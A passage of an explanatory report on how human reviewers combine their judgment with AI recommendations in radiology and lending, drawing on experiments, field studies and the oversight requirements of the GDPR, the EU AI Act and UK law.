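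A radiologist who only under-weights the AI ends up between their initial probability estimate and the one they would reach by using the AI perfectly. If this shift crosses the treatment threshold, perfect use would have crossed it too, so the radiologist gains less than they could, but their decisions don't get worse. Double-counting can make decisions worse because it can move the estimate past the correct one or away from it.

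(Strictly, the proof requires *d* to be exactly 1. If radiologists also discount their own readings, some harm is possible without double-counting. Agarwal and colleagues consider 0.88 close enough.)

In the example, under-weighting the AI also limits the effect of double-counting, giving 47% instead of 67%. Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more would make the reading less accurate unless the radiologist also learned to allow for the overlap.

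As a check, the researchers grouped the readings by the effect double-counting should have on them, then looked at what happened when the radiologists saw the AI's prediction.

| Where double-counting should move the radiologist | Share of readings | Change in distance from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| In the right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
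| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by each group's share of the readings, these changes add up to about +0.002. Smaller losses in the rest of the readings offset a large improvement in a quarter of them. The researchers estimate that someone who used the AI perfectly would have improved in all three groups.

Other experiments, including *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also find that people under-weight AI. In that experiment, the AI gave recommendations in words instead of exact probabilities. The causes may differ between professions. In Krass's interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring describes an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode AI predictions made with 95% confidence. The fact-checkers mainly overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists gave their own readings about the right weight and gave too little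 to the AI's.

### Why most cases should go to one or the other

A hospital could use the AI's prediction to decide who handles each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best assignment for airspace opacity. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

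If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction.

When the AI predicts with confidence that a condition is absent, seeing the prediction improves the radiologists' readings, but the AI alone does better still and costs nothing. When its prediction is uncertain, the radiologists do better than the AI, but seeing the prediction makes their readings worse. A radiologist with the AI is therefore the best choice in few cases.

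The assignment of cases that minimizes harm from errors would also save $4.90 in radiologists' time per patient, compared with having unaided radiologists read every X-ray. The calculation uses the measured results directly, so it would hold even if the updating equation were wrong. The result would change if radiologists got better at using the AI. There would be no reason to hide the prediction from a radiologist who used it perfectly, but the AI should still decide 21% of cases alone even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000.

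The radiologists in this experiment had additional information that improved their readings, and it was still a mistake to have them review every prediction.

The calculation covers one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes such assignments case by case and adapts to a new price for human readings without retraining.

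### How much depends on the reference standard

The Mount Sinai specialists saw the clinical history, so their standard may favour radiologists who also saw it. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with standards built from the participants' readings, each time excluding those of the radiologist being evaluated.

| Who set the standard | Effect of history on distance from the standard | Share of radiologists the AI beat |
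|---|---|---|
| Specialists with the history | −0.009 | 78% |
| Participants with the history | −0.014 | 43% |
| Participants without the history | +0.003 | 48% |

The history's measured benefit is larger when the reference standard comes from participants who saw the history, and it disappears when the standard comes from participants who didn't. Both standards are biased. If the ordering doctor's note mentions pneumonia, everyone who reads it may see more pneumonia, and if those readers also set the standard, their shared error will be scored as accuracy when the note is wrong. If readers without the note set the standard, radiologists get no credit for anything true they learn from it.

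An independent test, like the blood tests Guo and colleagues used for heart problems, would settle the matter, but most chest conditions have no such test. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, surgery or autopsy.

The AI's rank also falls from well above the typical radiologist to slightly below. This may be because participants share reading habits, which raises their scores when the standard is made from their own answers. The drop is still a reason not to rely heavily on the 78%.

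Some results also depend on how radiologists use the probability scale. When the researchers corrected for each radiologist's tendency to give probabilities that were too high or too low, the history's benefit shrank to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a similar check on the updating equation, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64, so the radiologists no longer gave the AI much less weight than their own readings. The version with double-counting still fitted best. The evidence for double-counting is therefore more robust than the evidence for under-weighting or for the history's value.

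Some of the harm may have a simpler cause, since the AI ranked patients well but seems to have given probabilities that were too high. In the first version of the experiment, its predictions averaged about 31%, but by the specialists' standard only about 16% of patients had airspace opacity and 13% had a cardiomediastinal abnormality. A radiologist who accepted an inflated 40% would become less accurate without double-counting anything. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant. If inflated probabilities are part of the problem, rescaling them would be much easier than retraining radiologists.

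The conclusion that the AI didn't help also needs qualifying. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions and converted the radiologists' probability estimates into yes-or-no answers. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate on their own, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI.

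### Whether the radiologists' advantage will last

CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses small images, 320 by 320 pixels. A system that read images better would leave less for radiologists to correct, even if the clinical histories remained as useful.

Radiologists may also get better at using AI. The experiment lasted at most a few sessions, whereas radiologists in a hospital would work with the AI for months. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Under-weighting may therefore fade with experience, but the fall in rejections doesn't show whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had become more willing to accept its answer regardless.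 Patient mortality didn't change.

Amin and colleagues show that in their model, if people don't learn to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own, a sufficiently accurate AI does better alone than with a person. If the overlap is small, the best arrangement as the AI becomes more accurate is at first a person with the AI, and later the AI alone. If the overlap is large, the best arrangement goes straight from the person alone to the AI alone, and the person should never see the AI's prediction. Two readers of the same X-ray are likely to be closer to the second case.

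The radiologists' other advantage is the history, which a hospital could give to the AI as text and numbers. von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, tested this with seven models that accept both images and text, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. They showed each model 180 images, split equally between X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. In a separate session, they asked again but included the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

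This short description raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. For the X-rays alone, accuracy rose from 12% to 23%, calculated from the published counts. Some answers changed from right to wrong, but many more were corrected.

The models didn't necessarily read the images any better with the description. Their explanations often relied more on the symptoms than on the image, even when the description was vague. They described findings that weren't in the image in 81% of answers without the description and 67% with it. If the note is wrong, a model that mostly follows it will repeat the ordering doctor's mistake, and a radiologist who has read the same note may not catch it.

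The accuracy figures are out of date because the researchers used the models between December 2024 and March 2025. They cite a later test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0% on a radiology board examination with many images, compared with 72.9% for the average human candidate. In the study, each model saw only one image per patient, and no radiologists took the same test. The results show that a system can benefit from clinical context, but not that it can use that context as well as a radiologist.

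In the interview with Krass, Moehring proposes that AI meant for people to use should be trained to focus on information they aren't already using. They could then correctly treat its prediction as independent evidence. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports his point that a slightly less accurate AI of this kind could produce better decisions than the most accurate one. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game, advice designed around what participants already knew similarly worked better than the most accurate advice. Moehring's idea has not yet been tested as a remedy in radiology.

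A hospital needs to settle who will make the final decision before it chooses what information to give the AI. If the AI will decide alone, it should have the clinical history, because only its own accuracy matters. If a radiologist who has read the history will decide, giving it to the AI as well adds to the evidence the radiologist could count twice, once directly and once through the AI's recommendation.

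## Loan officers and bankers reviewing financial recommendations

Researchers can use loan repayment to judge whether the reviewer or the software was right, without a panel of experts. Some loan reviewers see only the software's data, while others check documents or interview the applicant, so lending studies can help show how much additional information matters.

### Verified borrowers at LendingClub

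LendingClub, a large American platform for personal loans, prices its loans with an algorithm. It also verifies the income or employment of many borrowers, some of whom it picks at random. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, treats this verification as human review of the algorithm's price. It uses loan records from 2007 to 2020 to compare borrowers who went through verification with borrowers who had identical credit profiles but didn't.

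The verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The rate increases also predicted default, even after adjusting for the rate the algorithm had assigned. The researchers conclude that the reviewers detected risk the algorithm had missed.

The rate increases might also have caused the defaults, since a higher rate means larger monthly payments. To separate the two explanations, Woo and colleagues use a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding that moved interest rates. Their method, two-stage least squares, first estimates how much of each borrower's rate comes from the shock, then tests whether that part is related to default. The shock was unrelated to individual borrowers, so a relationship would show the effect of the higher payments.

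Suppose that borrowers whose rates rose by one percentage point after verification default 3 percentage points more often, but a one-point rise due to the shock increases defaults by only 0.5 points. The other 2.5 points then reflect existing risk, which the higher rate predicted but did not cause. Woo and colleagues find that prediction explains most of the relationship between rate increases and defaults. Their method assumes that the funding shock affected defaults only through interest rates. It would give the wrong answer if the shock also changed who borrowed from the platform.

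### What verification adds to the file

Woo and colleagues say that the reviewers processed the same borrower information differently from the algorithm. If so, the reviewers improved on a system that used its inputs poorly. But LendingClub's account of verification gives reason to doubt that the reviewers and the algorithm had the same information.

According to LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source*, the company may ask applicants for pay stubs, W-2 forms or other tax records. It may also ask for bank statements or contact the employer, according to a LendingClub help page. The company bases its offers partly on the applicant's income, which it may then have to confirm. If someone claims to earn $90,000 and the pay stubs show $60,000, the reviewer has information that the pricing model lacked.

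By the logic of the swapping test, reviewers who see only the profile can't predict which of two borrowers with identical profiles will default. They could improve on the algorithm's reading of the same data only by comparing groups, raising rates most for the kinds of borrower it underprices. Their predictive power supports the same-information explanation only if it comes from those differences between groups.

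The way LendingClub chooses whom to verify creates a further problem. It selects some borrowers at random and others because of something in their credit profile or application, conflicting or unusual information, or suspected fraud. LendingClub has verified 69.6% of the loans it has issued since 2008, so it probably picked many of these borrowers because something looked wrong. Matching on credit profiles corrects for this only if the reason for the check appears in the profile. Otherwise, verified borrowers may default more because of whatever prompted the check, which the company's software may have flagged before any person noticed it.

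It is also unclear how much human judgment is involved. LendingClub sometimes confirms income electronically through another company. If an applicant's answers are unsatisfactory, LendingClub says it may refuse the loan or ask for more information, but it doesn't mention raising the rate. The study is therefore weak evidence that people can read the same file better than an algorithm.

Woo and colleagues suggest that precaution may also explain part of the increase. In their model, charging a risky borrower too little is worse for reviewers than charging a safe one too much. Suppose a reviewer thinks the right rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 14%. If both errors are equally bad, the best choice is 12%. If undercharging by a point is three times as bad as overcharging by a point, the best choice is 13%, even though the reviewer has learned nothing bad about the borrower.

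Reviewers could be this cautious for several reasons, including interests that conflict with the lender's, uncertainty about the AI's recommendation, and dislike of algorithms. Adding the same margin to every loan wouldn't predict who defaults. But in this example the margin grows with the reviewer's uncertainty, and borrowers who are hard to assess may also default more often, so the reviewer's caution could be mistaken for insight into who will default.

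Even when reviewers interpret the same data better than the software, the lender may be able to build that improvement into the software. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studies business loans for which a scorecard proposes a risk rating and a manager sets the final one. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted the manager's rating with over 95% accuracy. The financial figures already in the scorecard helped predict the manager's rating, which suggests that the scorecard hadn't made full use of them.

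This doesn't show that the managers were right, because the model predicted their ratings, not defaults. The model also used qualitative inputs, such as assessments of how well a company is run, which someone still has to supply.

### Microloan evaluators with the model's data

A two-stage field experiment at a Chinese microlending company provides better evidence that people can improve on a model that has the same data. Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang, who report the experiment in *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), varied how much information the company's evaluators saw, whether they worked with the machine, and whether the machine explained its recommendations.

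W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports that some evaluators saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other lenders. Others saw about 60 more, including alcohol and tobacco purchases, online shopping, phone use, spending on game cards, and how often the applicant visited places like malls and hospitals.

| Who decided | Default rate |
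|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators with the larger set of data | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the larger set of data | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the larger set, the AI and its explanations | 3.1% |

The evaluators improved on the machine only when they had both the larger set of data and the explanations.

This result is unusual because the AI was much better than the evaluators on their own, and in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, adding a person typically worsened the results of such an AI. The evaluators had no phone call or interview to draw on. Lu and Zhang think that seeing unfamiliar data together with the machine's reasons made the evaluators think harder. The evaluators connected the new facts with others they had overlooked, and some of these connections corrected the machine's mistakes. They also reduced a gender bias that arose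 because the AI relied heavily on data about online gaming, which is more common among men.

A lower default rate doesn't by itself show better decisions, because a lender can lower it by approving fewer people. Suppose software approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and reviewers then refuse the 100 it rated riskiest among those 800. The default rate will probably fall, but the lender could have achieved the same result by using a stricter cutoff in the software. A fair comparison would hold the number of approvals constant or count the applicants each method turns away who would have repaid.

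### Overrides prompted by inconsistent reasons

Lu's research on when evaluators should disagree with an algorithm considers the borrowers wrongly turned away. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment that varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, by amounts that varied across the four conditions.

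Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. The evaluators reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals of people who went on to default.

Disagreeing with the algorithm more often did not improve decisions, and disagreeing too much made them worse. Evaluators disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but the difference did not improve results. Disagreement was useful when prompted by what the researchers call "self-contradiction", in which the algorithm's stated reasons seem inconsistent. For example, software might recommend refusing an applicant while listing mostly favourable factors. Showing evaluators the rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it made their overrides more often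 right.

The radiologists in the knee MRI study had no good way to tell when the AI was wrong. In this experiment, an inconsistent rationale seems to have been a strong enough sign that an answer was wrong.

A lender may not need people to notice when a recommendation contradicts its reasons, though. Both come from data the system already holds, so the lender could try to program a check for contradictions and then correct the model or send only those cases to an evaluator. Lu similarly recommends letting the algorithm decide routine cases and having people override it under defined rules that the lender can audit.

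### Using hard data to decide what to ask

A reviewer's own contribution may start with noticing something unusual in the data, even if software analyzes the data better. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2022), Miao Liu, an accounting researcher at Boston College, compared loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender with a machine-learning model. The model was much better at using hard information, which means facts that fit in a database, such as cash flows. The officers used only a few of the facts that were useful to the model, and focused on striking ones such as a large jump in cash flow.

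But the officers treated these striking facts as "red flags" that showed where to look for soft information, which comes from conversation and is hard to record in a database. A jump in cash flow might come from a one-off sale, a new customer or a loan from a relative, and the officer can ask which. Liu's finding suggests that limited attention does less harm when reviewers can ask questions.

### Half-hour interviews with business owners

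Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, study officers who do ask such questions. They work for a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. The company relied on human experts until 2020, then used AI alone until mid-2023. It brought people back partly because a 24% cap on interest rates limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers, and partly because competition was pushing it towards a wider range of clients.

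The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision and records the reasons.

The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the AI.

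| Average per loan | AI's proposal | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit (estimated for the AI) | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, though it proposes terms even when it recommends refusal. Overall, the officers appear to have raised profit by an average of 0.21% of the amount lent. They lowered profit on about 43% of the loans, and their worst decisions lost more than their best ones gained.

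### What the AI would have earned

The company's records show what it earned on the officers' terms, but Chen and colleagues had to estimate what it would have earned on the AI's. In one example, the AI proposed a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan and repaid it within a year, which earned the company 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much, so they credit the AI with a profit of 3,491 yuan and the officer with adding the other 2,442 yuan.

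But the AI's limit would have covered the full 100,000 yuan this borrower drew. If the borrower had drawn the same amount at the AI's higher rate, the profit would have been about 6,980 yuan, so the officer's decision would have cost the company about 1,050 yuan.

Chen and colleagues consider this alternative unrealistic because borrowers with larger limits draw almost proportionally more. That pattern may partly reflect officers giving larger limits to people who need more money. The assumption matters because the difference in loan size explains most of the officers' measured contribution.

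In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu is more troubled by another assumption, that each loan would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms. Suppose an officer doubles a loan and the borrower then can't keep up the payments. The calculation counts the AI's smaller loan as defaulting too, so it misses much of the damage caused by the officer's increase. Liu points out that the assumption also implies that the AI's terms add no information about default risk, which contradicts the reason for having the system.

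Chen and colleagues found broadly similar patterns among loans that didn't default. Looking only at these loans avoids the doubtful assumption about defaults, but it also excludes the loans on which an officer's mistake would have cost the most. Defaults in which the company loses the principal are very rare in any case, partly because China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives or business associates.

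The sample also contains no refused applicants, because privacy rules prevent the company from keeping their data. Officers may have refused some good borrowers whom the AI had approved. If officers approved people only after hearing something reassuring, the sample will make reassuring information look more valuable than it is. Chen and colleagues understand from the company that such refusals are rare, but Liu suggests that they ask for the exact rate. A rate below 5% would be of little concern, but a rate of 20% to 30% would mean that the comparisons between different kinds of loans need stronger caveats.

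The 0.21% gain depends on all these assumptions, so it isn't reliable evidence that the officers improved on the AI. The study is more useful for showing which loans they handled better and worse.

### What made the officers' decisions better or worse

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments to identify soft information. Three research assistants sorted 2,000 comments by topic, and a language model trained on their work sorted the rest. The table below converts the published effects into percentages of the amount lent. Each figure is the difference in the officers' contribution to profit between loans with the feature and loans without it.

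| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comments mention support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Long comments | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Comments discuss the business's prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −1.47 |
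| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Employee handling the application is in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Approved just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
| Approved in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

The positive differences fit the idea that reviewers add value through what they learn outside the system. One officer noted, for instance, that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now complete. Liu's red flags would prompt an officer to look for this kind of explanation.

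Officers did worse with borrowers from their own province, which suggests favouritism, although such ties could also have helped because the officers might know more about these borrowers. The company displays officers' progress on a large screen, and those who had fallen behind their colleagues may have approved weaker loans to catch up. In remote areas, officers were less able to supervise the employees who prepare the applications.

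Chen and colleagues interpret two of the features as signs of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better. One is that the borrower has loans from several lenders, which complicates the case and so favours the AI. The other is that the officer asks for documents, such as a business licence or bank statements, that the AI has already processed. Officers contributed less when they asked for these documents, and this comparison comes close to a test of review with the same information. However, they may have asked for documents mainly in difficult cases, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all the other features.

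Fatigue may explain why reviewers contribute less at busy times and around holidays. These two drops are the smallest of the negative differences, but they are among the easiest for a company to address.

Before July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating officers, and they were under pressure to approve many loans. That month it introduced a policy that gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate of those approved in the past 12 months. In the second half of the year, family support and business prospects were more strongly associated with the officers' contribution. The disadvantages of a shared home province and of remote areas shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

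Other problems got worse after the change. Falling behind colleagues and the two signs of algorithm aversion did more harm than before, and fatigue had a significant effect only after the change. Officers who faced consequences for bad loans may have put more effort into each decision, tired sooner, and trusted their own judgment over the AI's. The study had no comparison group, and the company separated the loan department from the department that finds customers at around the same time, so the new policy may not be the only cause.

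### Discretion over trade credit

An earlier experiment in the United States did not have to estimate hypothetical profits. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that scores customers for businesses that sell goods on credit. Its neural network gives each customer a risk score and recommends a credit line. The experiment included 428 of these sellers, which together had nearly 500,000 customers. The researchers randomly gave half of the sellers a slider for adjusting the model's figures and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the model's figures.

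Sellers in both groups made their own decisions, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, not people with a model acting alone. After the change, sellers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They shifted credit between customers without lending more overall, and their average increase was much larger than their average cut.

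Payment behaviour and credit scores later improved more among the customers of sellers with the slider. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For all other customers, extra discretion made no detectable difference, apparently because the model had enough public information that sellers could add little.

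These results suggest that a lender could reserve human review for borrowers its system has little data on. They also suggest that review will become less valuable as systems gain access to more sources. A future system might collect the facts that LendingClub's checks and the Zhejiang interviews produce, although it may be harder to record how credible a son's promise to help with a debt is.

Discretion had a different effect when several sellers competed for the same customer. Sellers with the slider ended up with worse credit risk, but their sales orders grew more. Costello and colleagues suggest that these sellers accepted more risk in return for future sales, while the model predicted only late payment. A reviewer whose decisions look worse on the model's measure may therefore be pursuing another of the organisation's goals. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra sales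 were worth the risk.

### Investment advice from a banker

Human involvement can also change what customers do with a recommendation. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They built a model to give investment advice and showed its output to bankers, who had the final say. The bankers significantly changed the type of advice, but its average quality did not decline.

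The researchers then approached customers visiting the bank and gave them money to invest. Each customer made an initial decision, received advice and then made a final decision. The researchers randomly gave each customer the AI's advice, the bankers' version labelled as coming from both the banker and the AI, or the bankers' version labelled as coming from a human.

Customers followed advice from a banker working with AI more closely than advice from AI alone, particularly for riskier investments, and earned more as a result. They followed the banker's advice equally closely whether or not they knew AI was involved, so the reason probably wasn't a belief that a banker and an AI together give better advice. A further online experiment suggested that the reason was emotional trust in the source.

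The bankers' review therefore benefited customers even though it didn't make the advice more accurate. This benefit depends on the advice being good, because a banker's involvement would presumably make people follow bad advice more closely too. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to the presence of a person, so a bank might get much of it even from an adviser who approves everything the AI recommends without really checking it.

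### Overriding a recommendation because it is unfair

A loan officer may also reject a financially sound recommendation because it treats some applicants unfairly. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit.

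Reviewers may override an AI recommendation because it penalises people for their race or sex, and such a recommendation may be unlawful. A bank that measured only repayment would count many of these overrides as errors, while one that also cared about equal treatment might count them as successes. The bank would need to record why reviewers override the AI to tell these decisions from ordinary mistakes.

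When their bonuses depended on repayment, the participants still wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as willful ignorance, because someone who doesn't know that the AI is biased can follow it without discomfort. The avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. They had trouble predicting how an explanation would help them. If a lender lets reviewers choose whether to open the explanation, few may therefore do so, especially if it pays them according to repayment. The lender could display the explanation in every case, but it can also test the model for bias directly instead of relying on reviewers to notice a pattern one applicant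 at a time.

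## What the law requires of a human reviewer

A bank may have to keep its underwriters even if it finds that they make the software's decisions worse, because the law requires a person to take part. The requirements for that person vary from rule to rule. Whether review under a given rule could improve a decision depends on what the reviewer must see, what power the reviewer must have, whether the reviewer must consult anything beyond the system's inputs, and whether anyone must show that review makes decisions better.

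### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

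A bank can therefore comply by having an underwriter review each recommendation before it takes effect, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Alternatively, it can let the software decide under one of the exceptions and make a person available to anyone who objects.

Article 22 sets no standard for the underwriter who reviews every case, but Europe's data protection authorities set one in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This standard doesn't require the underwriter to look for new facts. The person who handles objections may hear new facts, but only from applicants who object.

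### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay, and sells them to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman called OQ in the court papers, she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but declined to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

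The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected this division of roles. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced it.

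A score that practically determines the bank's decision therefore still falls under Article 22, even if an employee signs off on refusals. The ruling concerns a score that one company calculates and another uses, so it is less certain whether it applies to a bank with its own scoring software.

The ruling also gives banks an incentive to override scores without good reason. An underwriter who sees only the file, and whose software assesses files well, should rarely override it. But a bank that almost never departs from a score appears to draw strongly on it. Its underwriters could make the bank look more independent by overriding more often, even if most of those overrides were wrong. Phoning applicants is a better way to show independence, since what underwriters learn gives them sound reasons to depart from the score.

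Article 22 may change under amendments to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the amendments would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to have dropped the proposed restructuring of Article 22. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two agree on a text, the existing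 Article 22 applies.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. The company that develops a system, the "provider", must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

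- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system, the "deployer", must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A bank that forbade its underwriters to override the software, or never trained them to interpret its scores, would break these rules.

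Neither article requires an overseer to learn anything about the case that the system didn't use. An underwriter who rereads the same credit file and has full authority to change the result can satisfy both. Awareness of automation bias won't give that underwriter a way to tell which recommendations are wrong. In the ear and knee studies, clinicians rejected plenty of recommendations but had trouble picking the right ones to reject.

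Whether anyone must show that oversight works depends on how the word "effectively" in Article 14 is interpreted. The article defines the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it sets no test of whether a particular arrangement does so. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and reaching synergy. An underwriter who processes applications well during a software outage could still lower accuracy when the software is working.

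Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs could help a bank study overrides, though many loans take longer than six months to default.

These requirements are not yet binding. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

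### Two people for every biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so it may not apply where a false match does the most damage.

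Suppose the software reports 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Each verifier confirms 95% of the right matches and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Wrong matches confirmed | Right matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 100 | 0 |
| One verifier | 20 | 45 |
| Two, with independent errors | 4 | 88 |
| Two, with identical errors | 20 | 45 |

If the two verifiers' errors are independent, the second stops 16 more wrong matches but also rejects about 43 more right ones. That is worthwhile if acting on a wrong match is more than about 2.7 times as bad as missing a right one. It may well be that bad when a wrong match leads a security guard to detain the wrong person. If the two verifiers always make the same errors, the second adds nothing.

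Real verifiers will fall somewhere between the last two rows. They compare the same two photographs, so a bad camera angle will tend to mislead both. The requirement to verify "separately" should at least stop one from adopting the other's answer. But Article 14 doesn't require either of them to get information that the photographs lack, such as by checking an identity document or asking a question. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also allows one of them to be the person operating the system.

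### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of the EU's three exceptions to make most significant automated decisions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

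These duties apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't fully define the phrase, but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also specify in regulations what does and doesn't count.

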